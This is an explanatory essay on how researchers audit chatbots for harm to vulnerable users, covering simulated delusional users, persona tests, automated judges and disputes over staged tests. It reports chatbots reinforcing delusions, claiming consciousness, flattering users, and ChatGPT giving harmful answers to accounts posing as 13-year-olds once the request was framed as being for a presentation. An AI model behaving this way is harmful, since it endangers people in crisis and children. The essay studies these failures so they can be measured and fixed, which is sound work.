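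In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London had one researcher play "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima", claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The researchers then gave this history to five other models as though each had written the assistant's side. They tested each model with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. They used twelve test messages at all three lengths and four more only after the full history, which produced 200 replies in total. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour.

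The same history moved the models in opposite directions. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with the partial history and 2.12 with the full one. When asked about its consciousness, it at first denied having any, but after the full history it replied, "I am becoming". Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest risk score even without a history (1.65), and its rise was not quite statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more with the history. Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 with the partial history and 2.47 with the full one, and it apologised to Lee for replies that GPT-5.0 Instant had written. An audit using only single messages would have missed this interaction effect.

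The design does not show how likely each model is to get into such a conversation. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reported that the safer models grew more cautious "the longer the chats went on", which makes it sound as though every model had chatted with Lee for 116 turns, when only GPT-5.0 Instant had. Claude might have stopped the story at turn 10 or developed a different one. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the test as realistic, since a provider can replace a model partway through a user's long conversation. They also point out that the history became more disturbed as it became longer. A 116-turn conversation about gardening would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of content.

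### Which system did the auditor test?

Au Yeung and colleagues, like Nicholls and colleagues, reached their models through an API, which lets software send messages to a model directly. This can leave out parts of the system that most people meet in an app or on a website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 both on the ChatGPT website and through the API access that OpenAI provides for evaluating the chat models.

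They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania, AI consciousness and similar subjects. Each message started a 20-turn conversation with each model through each interface, for a total of 56 conversations. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user and responded to the replies instead of following a script. On the website, research assistants pasted in its messages by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as pushing back. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the scores below are averages per turn.

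| Score per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved far worse through the API, where it referred the user to help about one-fortieth as often as on the website. GPT-5 scored slightly worse on the website, though the difference in negative behaviour is well within the margin of error. GPT-4o's negative score was six and a half times GPT-5's through the API, but just over three times on the website. Both comparisons favour GPT-5, but an auditor who used only the API would have seen about twice the improvement that ordinary users got.

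Kirgis and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. One possible cause is OpenAI's router, which may pass a sensitive conversation from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. They saw no sign of the router in the API. If it was active on the website, some of the replies labeled GPT-4o there may have come from another model.

The averages also hide differences in timing. On the website, the two models referred the user to help at nearly the same overall rate, but GPT-4o did so most often around turn 4 and then less and less, whereas GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is probably more useful to someone whose delusion is growing, though neither model was reliable. One simulated user kept chatting while claiming to have called a crisis line, to be riding in an ambulance and then to have reached the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with it. The study is small,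 and its two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

The most awkward result for auditors is that the GPT-5 API endpoint's behaviour reversed in under two months. Sam Paech, a co-author, had tested the same endpoints in mid-August 2025 for his own benchmark, Spiral-Bench. Kirgis and colleagues compared his results on the same 14 opening messages with theirs from early October. The GPT-5 endpoint showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and roughly the opposite ratio in October. GPT-4o's endpoint hardly changed, so a difference in testing probably didn't cause the reversal.

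OpenAI's documentation describes the GPT-5 endpoint, "gpt-5-chat-latest", as pointing to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it can change while the name stays the same. Nicholls and colleagues avoided this problem for GPT-4o by testing a dated version from May 2024. That makes their result easier to repeat, but it also means they did not test the more sycophantic versions of GPT-4o that many people were using in 2025. Users of the website generally can't choose a dated version.

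"We audited GPT-5" is an incomplete description because a reader also needs to know the interface, the dates, the exact version if there is one, and the settings for memory and instructions. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so even their website tests don't show how the chatbot behaves with months of a user's history in memory. A court or regulator asking about a particular user needs to test the system as it was when that person used it, which is impossible if the provider has since changed it without keeping a copy.

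### Accounts that pose as children

A test account can add facts about the user that the messages alone don't contain, such as an age. For *Fake Friend*, an audit of ChatGPT, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025), a campaigning non-profit, used accounts on which they posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. They also sent their 60 prompts repeatedly through the API and classed 53 per cent of the 1,200 replies as harmful. OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but said that some conversations start out benign and move into sensitive territory, and that it was still improving how ChatGPT detects distress.

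The audit is good evidence that a determined 13-year-old could easily get around ChatGPT's safeguards. The 53 per cent is harder to interpret. It is the failure rate on 60 prompts that adults chose because they were risky, so it does not measure how often children ask such things. It also comes from the API, and Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that the rate in the app children use could be higher or lower. The figure does not show what difference the age made, because the researchers did not send the same prompts from adult accounts. If adults had received the same replies, that would have shown that ChatGPT made no allowance for age.

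### Did the tester produce the harm?

Companies often respond to such tests by blaming the tester. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, after hundreds of conversations, that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called this use of its product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02 per cent of its chatbots' replies to users under 18 over 30 days. It also added restrictions to make such conversations harder to have.

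Meta's figure and the Journal's finding can both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every thousand replies to minors is part of a romantic role-play, and that a fifth of those replies are sexual. The overall rate is then 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02 per cent, but a child who starts such a role-play will soon see sexual content. Meta's figure describes the average reply to a minor, while the Journal's tests concerned what happens when a minor seeks out sexual content. A parent may care more about the Journal's finding, and a provider deciding what to fix first needs both.

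The social media company X made this objection in a lawsuit against Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog. X sued in November 2023, four days after Media Matters published screenshots of advertisements for Apple, IBM and other companies next to pro-Nazi posts on X. According to X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023), Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old to get past an advertising filter for new users. The account followed only 30 others, all fringe figures or large advertisers, while a typical active user follows 219. The tester scrolled and refreshed until the account was receiving 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as an average user. X calls the resulting pairings of advertisements and posts "manufactured, inorganic, and extraordinarily rare". By its count, they made up about one in 110 million of that day's impressions, and only Media Matters saw those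 involving IBM, Comcast and Oracle.

If these allegations are accurate, the tester supplied an unusual user. But X's software still decided where to put the advertisements, and X accepts in its complaint that they appeared next to the posts. For a user who follows neo-Nazis and big brands, X's contribution is the difference between what its system did and what a system with a working filter would have done, however few such users there are. X's figure of one in 110 million doesn't measure that difference, because the denominator is all the impressions on the platform, most of them in feeds that presumably contained no neo-Nazi posts. To measure how well the filter works, one would divide only by the occasions when it had something to block.

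X has a stronger case about what Media Matters told its readers. The complaint alleges that the article left out how the tester had chosen the accounts and how often the tester had refreshed the feed, and that it used screenshots cropped so that readers couldn't see the surrounding posts. A reader could easily have concluded that ordinary users often saw such pairs of advertisements and posts. The headline said that X "has been placing" the advertisements there, which could be true of a handful of cases but suggests a regular practice.

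No court has yet decided who is right. Hetzner's *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock rules Elon Musk can take media...* (2024) reported that the case could go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid* (2025) reported that in July 2025 an appeals court told the trial court to reconsider whether to move it to California. A year later the case was still in Texas, and the two sides were fighting over documents. Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026) reported in April that Media Matters had to hand over those lists and information about its editorial process. In July the judge granted some of Media Matters' demands and ordered X to produce formerly public posts that the company had deleted, according to Mealey's' *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (2026). RCFP's *Media Matters for America v.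 Paxton* (2024) recounts that the Texas attorney general opened a separate investigation of Media Matters, alleging that it had "fraudulently manipulated data". An auditor can face years of legal costs before anyone rules on the method. AI companies have made similar complaints about prompts in copyright suits.

### Tests that are harder to dismiss

An auditor can answer much of the objection in advance by including matched control personas, which show what the contested trait adds. If Media Matters had run a second account with the same age, number of follows and amount of refreshing, but following ordinary political accounts instead of neo-Nazis, readers could have seen which of these choices produced the pairs. In an audit about delusions, control users without delusions also help catch the opposite error, treating healthy users as delusional. A chatbot that sends everyone to a psychiatrist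 would score very well if the audit used only delusional scripts.

Ordinary wording helps too. If a tester asks a chatbot to play a conscious being and it does, the tester has requested the result. Kirgis and colleagues told their simulated user to follow the chatbot into strange topics but not to lead it there. But some of their opening messages were already strange, including one that read "I AM THE AXIS". The implicit scripts in psychosis-bench are closer to what a worried person might type, and the models did worse on them, so cautious wording doesn't necessarily make an audit easier to pass.

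The auditor should also report every attempt. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 1 per cent of attempts. Someone who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and a single screenshot can't show whether it came from the first attempt or the three-hundredth. By the same arithmetic, if none of 300 attempts produces a dangerous reply, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean many dangerous replies on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

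An auditor who records every attempt can publish a rate alongside the examples. The auditor must also describe the users the rate applies to, because a scripted audit includes only the users its author wrote. Psychosis-bench, for example, has equal numbers of explicit and implicit scenarios, but nobody knows the proportion among real people in crisis. Its average score of 0.91 depends on that equal split, so the separate scores for explicit and implicit wording are more useful to a provider that knows its own users.

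## What can a simulated user that reacts show?

A user played by a language model, unlike a scripted one, can respond to a chatbot's advice by accepting it, arguing with it or changing the subject. A comparison between two chatbots then includes their influence on what the user writes next, which should count as part of what the chatbot adds. However, the two chatbots no longer receive the same messages. Only the description of the person, which the auditor gives to the model playing the user, stays the same.

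Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used this design in an audit called SIM-VAIL. The researchers described five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. They also described six intents, or things the user wants from the chatbot:

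- agreement with a distorted belief
- approval of a risky action, or help with it
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- a close bond with the chatbot
- agreement that the symptoms are nothing serious
- admiration for an extreme state, such as suffering or manic energy

Pairing each vulnerability with each intent gives 30 user profiles. The simulated user had three conversations per profile with each of nine chatbots, or 810 conversations in total (5 × 6 × 9 × 3). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each made two of the chatbots, and Meta made one.

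Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was instructed to steer towards the intent without stating it, and never to ask for explicit methods or step-by-step plans for self-harm, violence or crime. Because of that ban, a bad score had to come from how the chatbot handled, say, a manic user who thinks that rest is for ordinary people, and not from handing over dangerous instructions on request. Each conversation ran for up to ten turns of one message and one reply. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored the conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including a general one for concerning behaviour.

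The researchers also ran 18 conversations per chatbot with a healthy adult who had the same six intents. These scored significantly lower, so the chatbots weren't behaving equally badly with everyone. But the healthy user also brought smaller problems. When the intent was to play down symptoms, the depressed user might dismiss suicidal thoughts, while the healthy user might dismiss a week of poor sleep. Telling both of them not to worry is a much worse mistake with the depressed user. The control therefore can't separate the effect of the vulnerability from the effect of higher stakes.

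### Who was responsible?

Concerning behaviour was most severe with psychosis and mania and least severe with OCD. Users who wanted admiration, a close bond or help with a risky action drew the worst replies, and users who wanted reassurance drew the mildest. Users with OCD generally drew little concerning behaviour, except when they wanted a close bond or help with a risky action, such as making their checking rituals more efficient.

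The chatbots also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, so nearly all of its 90 conversations received the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest average. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except among xAI's Grok models.

Weilnhammer and colleagues report these effects as F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the differences between repeats of the same conversation. Chance alone would produce an F of about 1. F was 105.7 for vulnerability, 26.7 for intent and 102.4 for the chatbot. All the interactions were also significant, including those between vulnerability and intent (17.4), vulnerability and chatbot (4.7), and intent and chatbot (2.3).

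In a balanced grid like this one, an F statistic can be converted into a share of the variance by multiplying it by its degrees of freedom (for a single factor, the number of groups minus one) and dividing by the total for the whole grid. For the chatbot, that is 102.4 × 8 = 819 out of 2,761, or about 30 per cent. The user's profile accounts for about 33 per cent, counting vulnerability, intent and their combination. Another 18 per cent depends on which profile is paired with which chatbot, and the remaining fifth is variation between repeats.

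The shares attributed to user and chatbot depend on the mix of cases studied, as Lewontin argued about genes and environment, so they don't show that the two were about equally responsible. SIM-VAIL gave psychosis as many conversations as insecure attachment, and included older models alongside their replacements. If it had tested only chatbots as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4.5, there would have been almost no variation in the results for the user's profile to explain, however ill the simulated users were.

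The individual comparisons are more useful. The two Grok models behaved much like the other chatbots with users who had OCD, but far worse with manic users. Mania therefore made the outcome worse than OCD did on Grok, and Grok made the outcome worse than Claude did for the manic user. An auditor who holds either the user or the model responsible has to specify the other.

### Changing a single message

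Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that the harm comes from a loop, in which a reply that would comfort most people reinforces one person's particular illness. Reassurance can briefly calm someone with OCD, then lead them to seek more of it. Scores rose as the conversations went on, but that alone doesn't prove there is a loop. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee pointed out that a chatbot might keep getting worse with anyone in crisis, whatever they wrote. The researchers added two experiments in response.

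They looked in each conversation for the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour and was followed by at least one more turn. They found 518 suitable conversations, and their figure shows results for 482. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because only two of its conversations qualified.

The first experiment changed the user's message just before the bad reply. A model rewrote it so that the same person, in the same voice, sounded less certain of the harmful idea and more open to slowing down or getting help. The chatbot then replied again to both the original message and the rewritten one. Replying again to the original was an important precaution because the researchers had chosen the old replies for being bad. A second attempt would usually be somewhat better by chance, so using the old replies for comparison would have exaggerated the benefit of the rewrite. The replies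 to the rewritten messages scored much lower (t = −38.29).

The second experiment kept the user's message and replaced the bad reply with a safer one. The simulated user responded under its original instructions, and the original chatbot continued the conversation. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in a matching conversation that kept the bad reply (t = −9.33). Over the five turns after the replacement, the scores were lower by 0.68, 0.74, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, according to the *Peer Review File*. The apparent narrowing of the gap at the end was not statistically significant.

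A t statistic is an average difference divided by its standard error, so it mainly shows how strong the evidence is that there is any difference at all. The ratio of 38 to 9 therefore can't be used to assign the user four-fifths of the blame. With four times as many conversations, both figures would roughly double, even if the user and the model contributed the same amount as before. Dividing each by the square root of 482 removes the effect of sample size and leaves about 1.7 and 0.4, but these still aren't comparable, because the experiments measured different things.

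The first experiment scored the reply to the message that the researchers had changed. In the second, scoring began one turn later, so the effect of the change had to persist after a new message from a simulated user who was still pushing towards the same goal. The second result therefore leaves out the most obvious benefit of a safer reply, which is that the user never reads the bad one.

More fundamentally, each conversation in the first experiment stayed with the same chatbot. The result shows that this chatbot's reply depended on what the user wrote, but another chatbot might have replied safely to the original message. The size of the user's effect therefore depends partly on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is absent from the experiment because almost none of its conversations needed repair.

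The experiments answer the referee's objection, since the chatbots responded to changes in what the user wrote. The evidence that the chatbot also changes the user is weaker. After a safer reply, the simulated users pressed slightly less hard towards their goal. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, because the simulated users in the audit had instructions to keep pressing. The second experiment is more practical for a provider, because a company can check a reply before sending it but can't rewrite its users' messages.

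### Do doctors agree with the scores?

To check the automated scores, the researchers recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States, who gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The doctors' ratings of concerning behaviour correlated with the judge model's at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two doctors who rated the same exchange agreed slightly less, at 0.41.

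The judge model was therefore about as good as another doctor from this group, but the doctors agreed only modestly with each other. Most didn't disclose a specialty, and none of those who did were psychiatrists. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the full conversations himself and agreed more closely with the judge (0.73 on a related measure), but he had also designed the audit.

The doctors rated the realism of the user messages at 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1 per cent clearly artificial, even though they knew that an AI had written them. But they saw one exchange at a time, so they could not tell whether a real person would have continued in the same direction for ten turns.

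A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave the conversations similar overall risk scores, with a correlation of 0.91. In a separate check, models scored their own conversations 0.9 points lower on average than other models did. Claude Opus 4.5, which judged whole conversations, was not one of the nine chatbots audited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, and it scored individual turns, including its own. When GPT-5 served as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the main audit.

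### An auditor looking for failures

SIM-VAIL instructed its simulated user to play a vulnerable person and to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail. A real person with mania may push a chatbot towards agreement, but doesn't usually plan how to expose its weaknesses. The scores therefore show how badly a chatbot can behave under skilled pressure from someone with that profile. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

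The simulated user could also end the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed, so a chatbot that would have corrected a bad reply two turns later might not have had the chance. When the researchers continued the shortened conversations to ten turns, the average score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.23 points. Stopping early therefore didn't make the chatbots look worse than they were, at least over ten turns. That is still far shorter than some reported cases, in which people exchanged thousands of messages.

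SIM-VAIL tested all nine chatbots through programming interfaces. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved differently through such interfaces than on the ChatGPT website, so SIM-VAIL's ranking of models may differ from a ranking of the products people use.

### Users built from Reddit posts

SIM-VAIL's simulated users came from psychiatrists' descriptions, while Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, based theirs on real people's writing. They found 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling that the world is unreal. The controls posted in forums on subjects like cooking and engineering and had never posted in the mental-health forums. For each simulated user, a small version of GPT-5 read five posts by one person and imitated that person in a conversation with GPT-5,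 Llama or Qwen.

The two groups of Reddit users would have differed in many ways besides delusions. To reduce this problem, the researchers used each person's number of posts, vocabulary and subject matter to estimate how likely that person was to belong to the delusion group. They then compared people within bands of similar probability. This technique, called propensity score matching, can only balance the characteristics the researchers measured.

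A classifier estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that each user message was delusion-related. In conversations with GPT-5, this score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for the delusion group and fell by 0.013 for the controls. Results were similar for the other two models. In one example, a user daydreams about running a café, the chatbot replies that the place sounds more like a memory than a fantasy, and the user's score rises from 0.42 to 0.90.

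Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that conversations with AI can amplify delusion-related language. Their control changes the user but keeps the chatbot, so it shows that this language doesn't increase for everyone who has a long chat, but not that the chatbot causes the increase. To test that, they would have needed the same simulated users without a chatbot, perhaps writing a series of posts that nobody answers, because a model imitating someone's paranoid posts might drift further into paranoia on its own.

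The results have other weaknesses. Without matching, the delusion group's score in conversations with GPT-5 was almost flat, at −0.001 per turn. It is surprising that matching changed this group's trend so much, because it should mostly affect which controls count, and the researchers kept all 1,166 people in the delusion group. The control users also did not always stay in character. In the study's example, a control user begins by remarking on someone's large paycheck, but by the eighth message is offering to design sales packages if the chatbot will describe the buyer. The user has taken over the assistant's role, so the falling delusion score is weak evidence of how a person would respond.

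The most informative part of the study is a third set of conversations, which changed the system instead of the user. Before each reply, the chatbot received the delusion score of the user's latest message and an instruction to respond accordingly. For simulated users in the delusion group, scores with GPT-5 then fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising by 0.021. The café daydreamer's score dropped to 0.21 as the chatbot suggested that familiar thoughts can start to feel like memories. This comparison does estimate the system's part, with an informed version of the same chatbot as the baseline. The difference remained without the matching, when the informed chatbot's trend was −0.025.

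### The same person with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match between a vulnerable user and a control. The study used 40 reported cases of delusions involving chatbots, including Ms. A's, to create 30 fictional people, each with a delusional and a non-delusional version. Both versions began with the same everyday messages, became increasingly distressed over 16 turns, and ended with thoughts of harming themselves or others. In one case, a woman stops eating proper meals after a breakup, and in the delusional version she believes that the AI fills her up emotionally so that she doesn't need food. The study included 4,200 conversations with six models.

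The delusion had opposite effects on different models. In the final, most dangerous turns, the small open model OLMo-3-7B suggested outside help at least once in 66 per cent of conversations without the delusion and 22 per cent with it. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37 to 11 per cent. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more when the user was delusional.

The weaker models detected the user's distress. When asked to assess it before replying, they rated the user as at least moderately distressed in nearly all of the last four turns, with or without the delusion. But when the user gave the distress a spiritual or romantic meaning, the models often went along with that meaning instead of suggesting help.

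However, the two versions of each person differed in more than the delusion. The delusional user was also instructed to respond with excitement when the chatbot confirmed the belief, and never to correct or challenge what the chatbot said about itself. The user who was only distressed had no such instructions. The chatbot might have offered help less often partly because the delusional user was more agreeable. Adding a third version who was distressed and equally unwilling to contradict the chatbot, but not delusional, would separate the two explanations.

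The choice of model to play the user also limited how that user could react. Aquilina and colleagues chose an open Qwen model partly because the commercial models they tried often dropped the role and objected when a chatbot gave a harmful reply. Staying in character makes the test more consistent, but some real users would also object to harmful replies.

| Study | Control user | What the control helps rule out | What else differs |
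|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | A healthy adult with the same six intents | That the chatbots behave equally badly with everyone | The seriousness of the problem |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Reddit users from other forums, matched on activity and language | That delusional language rises in any long chat | Subject matter, and whether the user stays in character |
| Aquilina and colleagues | The same person with the same distress but no delusion | That distress, personality or the opening messages explain the result | Willingness to contradict the chatbot |

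All three controls change the user, so none of them can show what the system adds. Aquilina and colleagues also changed the system by giving the four open models different instructions. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying cut the odds of a more harmful rating to 0.36 times their usual level when the user was only distressed. When the user was also delusional, the odds were 0.36 × 2.69, or about 0.97, times their usual level, almost no improvement. Asking the model to assess delusional beliefs and then draft a recommendation for its reply did reduce how often it confirmed the delusion.

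Aquilina and colleagues caution that such comparisons can't fully establish what caused any single reply, because the simulated user reacts and the conversations diverge. A provider choosing between two sets of instructions can still use these comparisons, because real users would react too and the provider wants the combined result. But to explain why one late reply was dangerous, an auditor would have to give both versions the same history, as Nicholls and colleagues did with Lee's.

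## How far can simulated users and automated judges be trusted?

In most of these audits, one language model played the user and another scored the replies. Mistakes by either can distort how much of the harm is attributed to the user and how much to the system. A simulated user that is too compliant will give in to a chatbot that would only have annoyed a real person, so the auditor blames the system for influence it doesn't have. A simulated user that explains everything clearly never tests how the chatbot handles a muddled request, which hides a weakness. And if the simulated user escalates no matter what the chatbot writes, a bad outcome looks like the user's doing and a safer chatbot seems to make little difference.

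*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a shift of this kind in customer service. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in 18 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent has to change or return orders using a shop's database. The agent always ran on GPT-4o. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. These judgements don't show how another agent would have performed. A better agent might have asked a confused customer one more question and prevented a failure that the researchers attributed to the customer.

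### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison on τ-bench, with 451 people and 31 simulators given the same 165 tasks and the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. People wrote very short messages in 29 per cent of their turns, compared with 1 per cent for the GPT-4o simulator, and were polite in 15.3 per cent, compared with 49 per cent. They also held information back at first and complained when things went wrong. The people were acting out a customer's brief, so real customers may behave differently from both groups.

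Ordinary conversation shows similar gaps. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models, and had GPT-4o play a "twin" of each person based on their profile. On a ten-point scale of flattery and unwarranted agreement, the people averaged 1.18 and their twins 3.41. The people's conversations varied most when the subject was emotional well-being, while the twins' stayed similar. This is worrying for mental-health audits, where an unusual reaction may be the dangerous one. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations and found that the simulated users generally revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more.

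Simulated users may also stay in character too well. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a Gemini judge scored how closely users matched their descriptions, and gave real people 0.89 and prompted simulators 0.96. The gap shrank to 0.03 when GPT-5.6 was the judge. A person with a delusion may have doubts, or get bored and change the subject, and a simulator that never does so will exaggerate the user's contribution.

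### Does the user react to the chatbot?

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tests whether simulated users respond to a chatbot as people do. Huang took 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and cut each one after a reply that openly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Huang then had models write the user's next message and compared it with the real one. The table shows how often real and simulated users disputed the chatbot's reply or insisted on their own view.

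| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Luna pushed back just as often when the assistant had agreed with the user as when it had not. Its pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. For example, one user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, objected to it. In an audit of delusions, a simulated user like this would resist a chatbot that endorsed the delusion, which would make the chatbot look less harmful than it is. Telling the simulated user to hold on to the belief might prevent this, but then the auditor would be deciding in advance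 how firmly the user believes it.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the opposite problem. It pushed back about twice as often as people after a challenge, but the difference between its two rates was fairly close to theirs. It would therefore be poor at estimating how often users argue, but better at detecting whether a change in the chatbot makes them argue more. These results also depend on which judge labelled the messages. Of two alternative judges, one also found Luna less sensitive than people, and the other found almost no difference.

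Kirk and colleagues tested whether sycophancy by the user or the model predicted sycophancy by the other a turn later. The coefficient for the model's influence on the user was 0.057 in both human and simulated conversations, but the coefficient for the user's influence on the model was 0.151 with people and −0.084 with simulated twins. Flattery from real users preceded more sycophantic replies, while flattery from the twins preceded less sycophantic ones, so an auditor studying feedback loops with these twins would have got the user's influence on the model backwards.

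### Does the same person meet both systems?

A simulated user can change depending on which chatbot it talks to, even when the user description stays the same. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man talking to two chatbot health coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the model playing the man may portray him as a serious athlete. With the other coach, it may portray him as someone who rarely exercises. If he then prefers the second coach, the reason could be the difference between the coaches or the difference in how the man was portrayed.

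For each system a, the simulation estimates

average outcome = Σ (outcome for person x with system a) × P(x | a)

where the sum runs over all the people x who fit the description. In a randomized experiment on people, P(x | a) is the same for every system, because the system can't change who enrolled. In a simulation it can vary, which is the same problem as comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't.

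Lin and colleagues tested whether a conversation changes a simulated user's persona by asking questions whose answers it shouldn't affect. Simulated readers discussed a book with an agent instructed to either praise or criticise it, then gave their race, citizenship and politics. Their answers often differed between the two conditions, and the size of the difference varied widely between models. Adding details to the simulated readers' descriptions reduced this drift in many cases, especially when the details related to the topic. Adding general details, such as income and region, sometimes made it worse.

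In a delusion audit, the model simulating the user might infer that the user is less severely ill when the chatbot is cautious, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the resulting difference in outcomes to the chatbot. Auditors could check for this with little effort by asking each simulated user about their psychiatric history after the conversation.

### Models trained to imitate users

Some of these faults come from simulating users with a model trained to be a helpful assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. It learned to predict the user's next message, and when they would leave, from the conversation so far and a summary of their goal. In one test, an assistant said it didn't know the answer to a quiz question and asked the user for help. GPT-4o, playing the user,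 offered an answer about 61 per cent of the time, and UserLM-8b about 6 per cent.

When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in a set of coding and maths tasks, the assistant's score fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but nobody tried the same tasks with people, and UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't in the task. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that agents did worse with UserLM-8b and three other specialized models than with people. They attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, and UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. On their index of overall resemblance to people, UserLM-8b scored 62 and the best general model scored 76, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Liu and colleagues, however, judged UserLM-8b the closest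 to people of the seven simulators they tested, although some of their test conversations came from the collection it was trained on. UserLM-8b may therefore be better suited to simulating ordinary chats than to audits, which usually need a user with a detailed history.

User simulators are improving. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, which produces a valid conversation in about two attempts, where earlier models needed at least six. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators trying to tell a trained simulator from a real user were right 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Sounding human is a weak test of a simulator, though. When *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave simulators examples of real users' messages, the language became more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but each measure of behaviour improved for only three of ten models.

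### Do rankings survive, and for whom?

Kirk and colleagues' simulated twins predicted people's average preferences much better than individual ones. The twins ranked the four models in the same order as the people did, and the strength of their preferences correlated with the people's at 0.98, though four models are not many to rank. The twins picked their own person's favourite only 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

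The choice of simulator can also change the results. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, the same agent scored 67 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. An auditor comparing two agents should therefore repeat the comparison with several simulators, particularly if the agents' scores are close.

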